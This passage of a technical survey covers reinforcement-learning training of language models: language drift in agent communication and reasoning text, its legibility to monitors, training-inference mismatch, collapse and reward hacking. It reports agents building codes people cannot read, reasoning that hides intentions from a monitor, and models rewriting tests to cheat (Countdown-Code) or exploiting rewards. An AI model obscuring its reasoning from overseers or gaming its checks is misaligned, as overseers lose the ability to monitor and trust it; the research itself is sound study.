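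Instead of policy gradients, these agents used an approximation that passed the listener's error directly back through the words to the speaker. Their English still drifted, so drift does not require noisy reinforcement learning updates.

The main alternative is supervised self-play, which adds a loss on human text to the task loss, much as the negotiation researchers did with their interleaved updates:

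$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{human text}}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the German score improved almost as much as under seeded iterated learning, but English drifted. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 kept English intact, but the German score was 3.6 points lower.

*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), by the same researchers, found that supervised self-play failed more seriously in longer runs, with the English score collapsing suddenly after about 150,000 steps. A larger $\alpha$ only delayed the collapse. The gradients of the two losses were roughly perpendicular until the collapse started, when they began to point in opposite directions. This suggests that the losses conflicted but does not prove that the conflict caused the collapse.

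The supervised variant of seeded iterated learning applies the combined loss only to the teachers. The student speaker still learns purely by imitation, so conflicting gradients never reach it directly. This variant avoided the late collapse and ended with the highest English score of the methods compared. It also assigned higher probability to human translations than original seeded iterated learning did, though not as high as supervised self-play.

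### Language-model agents since 2025

Large language models can also drift away from English without training. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave one agent the symptoms of a fictional alien patient and another agent the treatment instructions. Each character they exchanged used one second of the available time. The agents adapted only through their conversation history.

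The experiment covered 120 runs with GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. When the agents had a tight character budget and could discuss conventions between rounds, they developed compact codes that people could not read. Their messages had a mean perplexity of about 1,700 under GPT-2, an older English language model, compared with 320 when the budget was generous and the agents could not discuss conventions. The weaker models Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B did not invent such codes, but weaker models could learn an existing code by watching others use it.

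A character budget makes full English sentences worse than a short code, so the incentive to drift from English is stronger here than in the signaling game, where English and the swapped code earn the same reward. The experiment shows that capable models can build a private language when it gives them an advantage, but it does not measure what joint reinforcement learning would do to them. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models also developed efficient, hard-to-read variants of language, but they did so because they were prompted to.

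Reward training can leave a large model's messages readable. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trained a vision-language speaker against a listener that predicts where people look as they hear a description. Descriptions shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0, but this was not a length collapse, because success with human listeners rose from 75.2 to 80.0 percent.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) measures drift between agents by testing them on the same events. It then certifies the terms on which they rarely disagree and restricts their reasoning to those terms, which cut disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51 percent. But two agents that had both swapped the meanings of "push red" and "push blue" would agree perfectly, so the test can detect drift from human usage only if it also includes people or a model anchored to human usage.

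The 2025 thesis *Multi-Agent Language Models* recommends limiting drift by training only a small set of added weights, freezing some layers or penalizing divergence from the original model. These methods restrict how much the model can change, but two agents need to change very little to agree on a new meaning for an ordinary sentence. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports drift in single models trained on unfamiliar reasoning tasks, so drift doesn't require a partner.

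## Language drift in the reasoning text of large models

Reasoning models write intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. An exact check of the answer does not constrain the wording of those steps, so the text can drift from ordinary language.

### Mixed languages and illegible passages

An early case was DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025), which DeepSeek trained with verifiable rewards. The company reported that the model's reasoning text was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, as Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller recount in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*.

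In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) counted such switches in several models' answers to the MATH500 problems. The figures are for problems posed in Chinese.

| Model | Last training stage | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | human examples and feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 |
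| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | human examples and feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with a reward for one language | 27.1% | 4.39 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the RLVR stage triggers language mixing. The Qwen family fits this well, but the DeepSeek family does not. R1-Zero switched languages on only slightly more problems than V3, and R1 switched more than R1-Zero even though DeepSeek had rewarded it for keeping to one language. Li and colleagues suggest that their results differ from DeepSeek's because they always took the most likely next token.

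Better evidence comes from checkpoints of a single training run, where language mixing increased steadily. Responses that mixed languages also scored higher than the others in their GRPO group, so the algorithm reinforced them.

Other passages are not in any recognizable language. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose (2025) found that frontier reasoning models sometimes write apparent nonsense in the middle of otherwise valid reasoning. Sullivan and Koller also quote reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced in a test by the evaluation organization METR, which includes lines such as "Ear illusions" and "But forging above".

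Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, describes a more extreme case. Near the end of training, reasoning that began in understandable language became incomprehensible in most long attempts at a card puzzle. The model joined card symbols, arrows and invented terms with hyphens, and added skull emojis and a German curse. Parts of the reasoning still make sense. For example, "2♣→cell" evidently means moving the two of clubs to a holding cell. The model usually returned to normal writing shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

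The finished Mythos 5's reasoning was somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with rare passages that were almost completely illegible. Even so, it was generally worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at hiding its intentions from a monitor that reads its reasoning. The forum post *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses* quotes a similar finding for Claude Sonnet 5, whose measures of illegible thinking rose somewhat, mostly because of dense or repetitive text and occasional tokens in the wrong language.

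Odd wording also appears in text meant for users. People call the style of Claude and some other coding agents "Claudish". The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* describes it as very concise statements built from technical expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing".

### A verbal habit traced to one reward

OpenAI found a likely cause for one such habit. After it launched GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as other responses.

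OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs with these words in 76.2 percent of the datasets. As mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt, they also rose without it by nearly the same proportion, from a lower base.

Outputs with goblins also ended up among the examples for later supervised training, which made new models more likely to write about goblins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in that model's supervised training data. The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. The evidence is correlational because OpenAI does not report a run trained without the reward, but the comparison of outputs for the same task makes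 the explanation convincing.

### What an outcome reward leaves free

Personality rewards apply to the wording itself. An exact check does not, and Sullivan and Koller try to prove what follows from that. Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the reasoning text and $y$ the answer. They define the language drift of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{HL}}(z,y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y \mid x)\big)\big],$$

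where $P_{\mathrm{HL}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. Nobody can compute this distribution, so the definition serves for proofs, not for measurement.

This measure of drift puts the human distribution first, the reverse of the usual KL penalty. Drift is therefore large when the policy assigns very little probability to text that people write. A policy that samples from the human distribution half the time and writes gibberish otherwise has a drift of at most ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

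The first theorem states that training on an outcome reward permits unlimited drift. The expected reward is the probability of the right answer, added up over every possible reasoning text:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z).$$

Language drift can grow without limit even if expected reward never falls. An example is a mixture of the starting policy and a second policy that always writes the text people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer. As the second policy's share increases, ordinary reasoning becomes rarer and drift grows, though slowly. When 99 percent of responses come from the second policy, drift has risen by only about ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

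In supervised training the model learns to predict example responses, including their reasoning. The loss is the average of $-\log \pi(z,y \mid x)$ over the examples, and it becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to their reasoning. By the second theorem, a run whose loss never rises can therefore drift only up to a fixed bound. The bound may be loose if the examples are unlike human writing, and Sullivan and Koller accept that a supervised run can drift further than a reinforcement learning run on the same task.

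These theorems describe possible outcomes of each method rather than typical ones. The first also assumes no KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalized optimum derived earlier gives every response at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its starting probability, so drift can rise by at most $1/\beta$, or 10 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1. Drift can be unlimited in the many RLVR systems that drop the penalty.

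### Guessing answers from partial reasoning

To see whether drift occurs in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained three base models on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. They trained each model with five random seeds by reinforcement learning and five by supervised learning, for 30 runs in all. They then measured how well other models could follow the reasoning:

1. The trained policy writes its reasoning and an answer to a problem.
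2. The researchers cut the reasoning off at ten points, from 0 to 90 percent of its length.
3. Three small instruction-tuned models each read the partial text, without the problem, and guess the policy's answer.
4. The score is how often the guess agrees with the policy's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Wang and colleagues (2025) and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) used similar designs. The 2026 paper gave partial reasoning from 12 models to weaker models, using 84,396 reasoning texts, and found that leading open models did relatively poorly at helping the weaker ones.

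Each legibility gap below is the area between two curves, calculated as the score after reinforcement learning minus the score after supervised learning. A negative gap means readers followed the reinforcement learning runs less well. "Matched" rows compare checkpoints with similar accuracy. "Sibling" readers are the other four runs of the same model trained by the same method.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
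|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, first or last answer | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised learning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Gap, outside readers, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Gap, outside readers, matched | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Gap, sibling readers, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Gap, sibling readers, matched | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

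Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between models to how new the task was to each. Base models tend to answer a question and then continue with another question of their own, and the reward counted only the last answer. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, so about two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems, and Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that new ways of writing came with the new behavior.

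The experiment supports this only weakly. Only one of the three models, Qwen, already knew the task, and it differs from the others in many other ways. The experiment also compares the reinforcement learning runs with supervised runs, not with the untrained models. Supervised training on human solutions may have made Llama and Gemma easier to follow, in which case the gap would appear even if reinforcement learning had changed nothing.

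Faulty reasoning could also lower the score without any change of language. Even after training, Llama and Gemma got most problems wrong, so a reader often has to guess which wrong answer the policy gave. In one sample, Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23". Matching for accuracy controls for the number of errors but not for their type. Drift is clearer in a problem about a dog groomer who charges $100. Llama called this "the total cost of the dog" and still gave the right answer. The samples are mostly stilted, repetitive English, and Sullivan and Koller note that they are far from the illegible passages in some frontier models.

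The researchers conclude from the sibling results that each run drifts in its own direction, so a model trained on the same data might be unable to monitor another's reasoning. That is plausible for Llama and Gemma, but supervised runs all imitate the same solutions, which should make them unusually good at following each other's reasoning. Reasoning that is hard for outsiders to follow could also be hard for siblings, even if the runs drift in the same direction.

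### Does legible reasoning cost reward?

Sullivan and Koller make a stronger claim in their third theorem than in the other two. For any limit on drift, some higher limit allows a higher expected reward. They interpret this to mean that developers cannot keep reasoning legible without giving up performance.

The proof holds even if the reasoning stays legible. A policy that maximizes the reward gives the best answer with probability 1, but people sometimes give other answers, so the policy's drift is infinite by this definition.

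Suppose people answer a problem correctly 90 percent of the time, whichever line of reasoning they write down. A policy writes exactly the same reasoning in the same proportions but makes fewer mistakes at the end. If its error rate is $q$, its drift is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{1-q} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{q}.$$

| Error rate $q$ | Expected reward | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.14 |
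| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.60 |
| 0.0001% | 0.999999 | 1.06 |

Drift goes to infinity as errors disappear, even though the wording of the reasoning does not change. In this example, capping drift at 1.06 nats loses only one millionth of the reward.

Sullivan and Koller concede that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but they maintain that this is still language drift. Their example is a problem so hard that people usually reason their way to a wrong answer. A policy that wrote the same faulty reasoning and then gave the right answer would have changed what the reasoning means. But the policy could instead write correct reasoning that people can easily read but seldom find. Under the definition, that is drift too, because any departure from what people usually write counts as a departure from human language. Sullivan and Koller also say they have not established how steep the trade-off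 is in practice, and they report no experiment on it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a more direct estimate of how much performance is lost by rewarding language consistency. It compares training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the reward. The model trained without it kept less and less to one language as training went on. Adding the reward kept consistency stable, with comparable mathematics performance and slightly worse coding performance. The loss is small, but the reward covers only the choice of language, and text in a single language can still be hard to follow.

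Li and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy when they blocked tokens from the other language during generation. Forcing QwQ-32B-Preview to reason only in Chinese lowered its accuracy on the Chinese version of MATH500 by 5.6 percentage points, but raised it on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which covers 15 languages, reports that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script also improved accuracy.

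Blocking tokens restricts a model that has already learned to mix languages, whereas the model in DeepSeek's comparison could adapt during training. That comparison is therefore better evidence of what a developer would lose by training for readable text from the start.

### Why the wording becomes odd

The lack of pressure on the text makes drift possible but does not explain why it happens. At the optimum of the penalized objective, correct responses keep their original proportions relative to one another, so odd text can become more common only if it leads to correct answers more often than ordinary text does. During actual training, odd text can also spread by chance.

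Chance may matter most on hard problems, where successes are rare. When only one response in a GRPO group is correct, the update strongly reinforces any stray words in it along with the solution. Over many successes, updates should discourage unhelpful words as often as they reinforce them, but with few successes, the model could keep using words that early updates reinforced by chance. This would make drift worse on new tasks and different in every run, as Sullivan and Koller report, even if the odd words were useless. It could also explain occasional words in the wrong language.

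Other odd text may be useful shorthand. Li and colleagues note that the English word "undefined" takes one token, while each of its two Chinese equivalents takes two and is more ambiguous. Symbols for cards and moves save space in a long puzzle, which is consistent with Anthropic's observation that illegible reasoning appeared in long attempts. *Why does Claude seem to make abstract things into actors*, a forum post, argues that Claudish packs complex relations into few words and that plain translations are much longer.

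Compression cannot be the whole explanation, though. The card-puzzle reasoning repeats skull emojis and exclamations, which save no space. In an example of Claudish that Sullivan and Koller reproduce, the plain version, "Only owners can merge", is shorter than the original, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land".

Deletion experiments can help separate useful text from noise. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose found that removing the illegible parts of the reasoning considerably reduced performance, so at least some of this text helps the model. The result does not show that the text had to be illegible to help. Testing that would require replacing it with a plain paraphrase and checking whether accuracy drops.

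Sullivan and Koller ran a related check on their own small models, replacing the reasoning for one problem with reasoning of similar length for another. The probability of the original answer fell by roughly 0.6 in the Llama runs trained by reinforcement learning and by almost 0.9 in the Qwen runs. The content of the reasoning clearly mattered, but the test does not separate the effect of unusual wording from that of the numbers and calculations around it.

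A reward for specific phrasing, which caused the goblins, is the easiest explanation to test because developers can compare scores with and without the phrase. This explanation applies directly only to text that a scorer reads. Hidden reasoning could still pick up a habit rewarded in the answers, since the same weights produce both.

No single explanation covers all the cases. The deletion result makes it unlikely that the illegible passages Jose studied are pure noise, while a reward best explains the goblins. The evidence does not settle whether GPT-5's strange fragments are shorthand or accidents.

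### Drift while the true reward rises

When answers improve while the reasoning drifts, the reward is accurate but may be incomplete, and checking answers more accurately won't stop the drift. Developers who want readable reasoning need a separate reward term for the text, such as DeepSeek's consistency reward.

Reward hacking looks different from language drift in the measurements. Sullivan and Koller exclude from their analysis cases like a model that repeats one token to score well on a learned sentiment classifier. *DeepSeek-R1* also shows a run in which the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, whereas language mixing need not lower accuracy. The goblins are closer to reward hacking, on a small scale, because the personality reward gave extra reward for creature words that did not improve the answer.

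People who check a model by reading its reasoning text may miss steps it relied on if those steps are illegible. Readable text can also mislead them, since *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) finds that wording is a reasonably good guide to which steps mattered in incorrect responses but hardly any guide in correct ones.

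## Telling a faulty reward from an unstable optimizer

Training curves alone rarely show why a run collapsed, because a faulty reward and an unstable optimizer can both lead to useless text. Repeating the run with only the reward or only the optimizer's update rule corrected gives better evidence. Whichever correction prevents the collapse shows which part was at fault.

A repair to the optimizer that slows the policy's learning may only postpone reward hacking until after the experiment ends. In the extreme case, a learning rate of zero prevents every kind of collapse but doesn't show what caused it. Avoiding collapse after a repair is therefore good evidence that the optimizer was at fault only if the new run gets well past the reward at which the old one failed.

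### A collapse cured by changing the sampling software

Most systems run the policy in two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM samples the responses quickly, and a separate trainer computes the gradients. The programs do the same calculation with different code, and adding numbers in a different order can change how the result is rounded. They therefore give slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch.

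*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether such small differences matter. The researchers built VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems with REINFORCE, once with each engine.

| | vLLM before the decline (step 280) | vLLM after the decline | VeXact |
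|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| Reward on AIME 2024 | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

The reward, the data and the algorithm were the same in both runs. The VeXact run also reached a much higher reward than the other run had when it failed, so slower learning alone does not explain why the VeXact run did not fail.

GRPO gave the same result on Qwen3-1.7B. Its clipping ratio uses each token's old probability, which developers can recompute in the trainer or take from the inference engine. With recomputed probabilities, reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to near zero by step 1,665. With the engine's probabilities, reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, reward held at around 0.93. The pattern was similar with other random seeds and a Llama model.

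Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain how tiny errors can push in a consistent direction. Let $q$ be the sampler's distribution over the next token, $a$ the expected advantage after each token, and $s$ the gradient of the trainer's log-probability. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[a\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[a]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \mathrm{Cov}_q(a,s).$$

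The covariance term favors tokens that do better than their alternatives. The other term, the drift, is zero when the sampler and trainer agree, because $s$ then averages to zero.

Suppose the trainer gives a rare token a probability of 0.010 and the sampler gives it 0.015. The average of $s$ for that token's logit is then 0.005. If the expected advantage is +1 whichever token comes next, training still raises the rare token's logit. If it is −1, training lowers the logit and widens the gap between the two programs.

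### Single tokens and gradient spikes

The mismatch between sampler and trainer probabilities is usually small on average, but it can be large for a few tokens. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and as low as 0.01 in the trainer, while other tokens in the same response differed by about 0.001. One such token was often enough to trigger a collapse, in which entropy, gradient norm (the size of the gradient) and mismatch surged together.

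Clipping can fail to limit an error in the opposite direction. Suppose the sampler drew a token at probability 0.01 and the trainer gives it 0.4. If the ratio uses the sampler's probability as its denominator, it is 40. With an advantage of −1, the clipped objective takes the smaller of −40 and −1.2, which is −40, so clipping has no effect and that token can dominate the gradient for the whole batch.

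The usual correction weights each token by its trainer probability divided by its sampler probability, with a cap on the weight. In the VeXact study, combining capped weights with the removal of responses that had a large total mismatch came close to the exact engine. *LongCat-Next* reports that weighting delayed the surge in entropy by only a few steps, whereas strict filtering kept the bad samples out of training.

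A fixed cap also affects tokens unevenly. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the mismatch as a shift in log-odds. A shift of 0.5 multiplies a probability of 0.01 by 1.64 but a probability of 0.9 by only 1.04. A cap of 2 never affects a token sampled with probability 0.9, because its weight cannot exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The paper proposes tightening the cap as confidence rises.

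### Stale samples

To save time, many systems keep sampling from old weights while the trainer moves on. Li and colleagues separate this from rounding error by evaluating the old weights, $\theta_{\text{old}}$, in the trainer:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{q} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}.$$

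Qwen3-0.6B was trained for 40 steps on an arithmetic puzzle whose answers were checked exactly. One sampler used coarse 8-bit numbers, and another kept the initial weights throughout training. The untrained model solved 8.2 percent of test puzzles, and training on fresh samples at normal precision raised this to 46.5 percent.

| Correction | Accuracy, 8-bit sampler | Accuracy, stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
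| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Drift removed | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Capped weights and drift removed | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Without a correction, stale samples left the policy worse than before training, even though the reward was exact. Removing the drift fully fixed the rounding problem but not the staleness problem. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to a feedback loop in which a biased update increases the policy lag, which makes the next update more biased. Rounding error, by contrast, stayed about the same size.

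Weighting interrupts the loop only as long as the weight isn't concentrated on a few tokens. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, which for weights $w_i$ on $n$ tokens is the fraction $(\sum w_i)^2 / (n\sum w_i^2)$. If 99 tokens have weight 1 and one has weight 15, the fraction is 0.40. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it fell below one half at step 11, the same step at which the weighted run began to depart from normal training. Li and colleagues therefore refresh the sampler's parameters whenever the fraction falls below one half.

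Forty steps may be too few to show that rounding error stays constant. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch grows during training and addresses it by scheduling the learning rate.

### Lazy likelihood displacement in search agents

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that answer questions by querying a search engine. The reward was an exact match with the known answer. Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps in all four Qwen2.5 models tested.

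They trace the failure to what they call lazy likelihood displacement, in which training fails to make correct responses more likely, or even makes them less likely. It developed in three phases:

1. Reward rose, but the likelihood of correct responses stayed flat.
2. From about step 60 to step 120, that likelihood fell slowly while reward kept rising and the gradient norm stayed steady.
3. After step 120, likelihood dropped sharply, the gradient norm surged and reward collapsed.

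This is partly because right and wrong responses often begin with the same search. By step 140, about 60 percent of wrong responses opened with a search that found the right documents, and GRPO penalized that search along with the rest of the response. Suppose a group has four right and four wrong answers, and the good search appears in all four right responses and two of the wrong ones. With advantages of +1 for right responses and −1 for wrong ones, the search gets a total credit of 2, instead of the 4 it would get if it weren't penalized in the wrong responses.

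Sharing a search therefore weakens the push toward it but does not reverse it. Deng and colleagues attribute the reversal to wrong responses that are unlikely under the policy but have internal representations similar to those of right ones. The gradient on a sampled token's logit is proportional to one minus its probability, so a token with probability 0.1 produces nine times the gradient of one with probability 0.9. Pushing down unlikely wrong tokens can then make similar correct responses less likely too. As the correct responses become less likely, the gradients grow, which can lower their probability further.

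The remedy adds a penalty to the loss and leaves the reward unchanged. The penalty is $\lambda \max(0, \log \pi_{\text{old}} - \log \pi_\theta)$ per token, for responses with a non-negative advantage, and it applies only if the total likelihood of an action, such as one search, has fallen. Without the penalty, one model collapsed around step 200. It collapsed around step 220 with $\lambda$ at 0.01, and did not collapse in the 500 steps shown with $\lambda$ at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.480 on seven benchmarks with the penalty, compared with 0.350 for the best pre-collapse checkpoint trained without it.

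This is strong evidence that the reward was not at fault, but weaker evidence for the particular mechanism, because a penalty on falling likelihood would also limit damage from mismatched probabilities. Repeating the experiment with an engine like VeXact would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Noise that accumulates

Random errors in the updates can reduce variety even if they average to zero. If a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability and noise moves it to 60/40 in either direction, its entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats. The next batch comes from the changed policy, so nothing pulls it back to 50/50.

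*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan et al., 2026) proves more generally that expected entropy falls at every step if updates have zero mean and entropy is concave along each of them. To test this, the researchers gave every response the same reward, which carries no information. Entropy declined over time, even when the reward was −1 and training mostly penalized likely responses.

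The theorem applies only where entropy is concave in the quantity that training changes. Entropy is always concave in the probabilities, but training changes the logits. For a choice between two tokens, entropy stops being concave in the logit once one token's probability exceeds about 82 percent, and above that, small zero-mean noise raises expected entropy. Language models give one token a higher probability than this at many positions. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that noise lowers entropy, but they do not show how much of the entropy loss in ordinary training comes from noise. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, which reduces the noise, slowed the loss of entropy and reached a similar final reward.

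Noise also matters when developers cut off long answers. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave zero reward to any response over a length limit, and early in training nearly half the prompts got no reward in all 16 attempts. Standard GRPO lost accuracy. *DLER* then kept the same reward but normalized advantages over the whole batch, raised the upper clipping limit and dropped prompts whose attempts all got the same score. Accuracy recovered fully while responses became over 70 percent shorter, so the length limit had not caused the loss by itself.

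### Repairing the reward instead

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite test, changing the reward while keeping the optimizer fixed. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on clinical counseling and creative writing, with a preference model as the reward. Every five steps, another language model read a sample of responses and could add a penalty for a bad habit that the preference model seemed to favor. A judge then checked every response for the listed habits, and each one it found lowered the reward by 0.5 points.

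| | Counseling, best | Counseling, end | Writing, best | Writing, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, scores on outside benchmarks fell while the preference score kept rising, and almost every story came to contain the word "galactic". With penalties, the benchmark scores reached higher peaks, which suggests that the penalties changed what the policy learned. If they had only slowed the policy along the same path, the peaks would not have been higher.

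A flawed reward doesn't always lead to hacking. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models could earn reward either by solving an arithmetic puzzle or by rewriting the test that checked their answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them, but after supervised training on examples of which 1.2 percent contained cheating, it cheated in over 96 percent of cases. The reward and the algorithm were the same in both runs, so a stable run does not prove that the reward is sound.

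One project can also need repairs to both the optimizer and the reward. In *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's report on prolonged training with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, performance on programming problems dropped sharply when the first run continued too long. Resetting the training state restored performance under the same rewards. Two runs later, responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. The researchers then changed the reward to penalize responses that did not end properly.

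### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

With learned rewards, a KL penalty has acted much like early stopping, as described earlier. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Without regularization, the hacking rate reached 49.8 percent. A strong KL penalty suppressed the hacking but also blocked most of the useful learning, keeping accuracy within three points of the untrained model's.

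Huang and colleagues propose a narrower penalty that compares the policy with the reference only among responses marked correct. It doesn't penalize the policy for giving fewer wrong answers, but it keeps the mix of correct ones close to the reference's. In their experiments, this allowed higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved about as much variety.

A small KL divergence from the starting model doesn't guarantee that a policy is safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and its result depends on how often the starting model produces outputs with extreme reward errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, there are policies with arbitrarily high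 average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence.

Suppose, for example, that the probability that a response scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A new policy gives such responses a total probability of $10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before, which raises average reward by at least about 10. The last column repeats the calculation for a light tail, where the original probability is $e^{-t}$.

| Score $t$ | Share of extreme responses | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
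|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00002 | 10.0 |

If the extreme scores are pure error, true reward hardly changes, because almost all responses are unchanged. With a light-tailed reward, raising the average by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit.

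The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. The two reward models Kwa and colleagues tested also looked mostly light-tailed. A direct search for high-scoring text found a response so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by only about 0.02. However, Kwa and colleagues note that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality.

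Bounding the reward removes this danger. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.08 lets the expected reward rise by at most 0.2. But a bounded reward can still be wrong, as with the judge that gave full marks to empty answers.

### Resets, entropy targets and other remedies

NVIDIA's ProRL used a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy, because the penalty increasingly dominated the loss as the policy moved away from the reference. Each reset also cleared the optimizer's running averages, so it is unclear which change restored progress. Resets suit an exact reward, where moving further is usually useful. With a flawed reward, they also let the policy move further toward an exploit before the KL penalty restrains it again.

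An entropy bonus with a target applies only when entropy falls below that target, which avoids some of the problems with a fixed weight. In *Scaling Up RL*, this bonus prevented entropy collapse, as did a small KL penalty or wider clipping, but the target needed careful calibration. Sampling at a higher temperature only delayed the decline in entropy.

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that controls entropy by adjusting the clipping limits. In one version, the method raises the upper limit for unlikely tokens when entropy falls to a fifth of its starting value. Once entropy rises above a ceiling that declines during training, the method returns the upper limit to its previous value and loosens the lower limit for unlikely tokens, which reduces entropy again.

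If the reward is faulty, a wider clipping range also helps rare exploits spread. With NVIDIA's upper limit of 1.4, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.95 in about 14 batches, compared with 25 at the usual limit.

Early stopping works whatever the cause, provided that someone measures true quality separately. It preserves the best checkpoint but forgoes any further gains from fixing the cause. In the VeXact comparison, stopping the vLLM run before its decline would have kept an AIME reward of about 0.29, when 0.53 was possible.

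Uncertainty penalties lower the reward for responses that the reward model is uncertain about, so they don't penalize exploits that it scores highly with confidence. Retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs corrects errors that have already appeared, but the policy can find others. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the habits they had found in the policy, and reward hacking still occurred.

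### Does entropy or KL control treat the cause?

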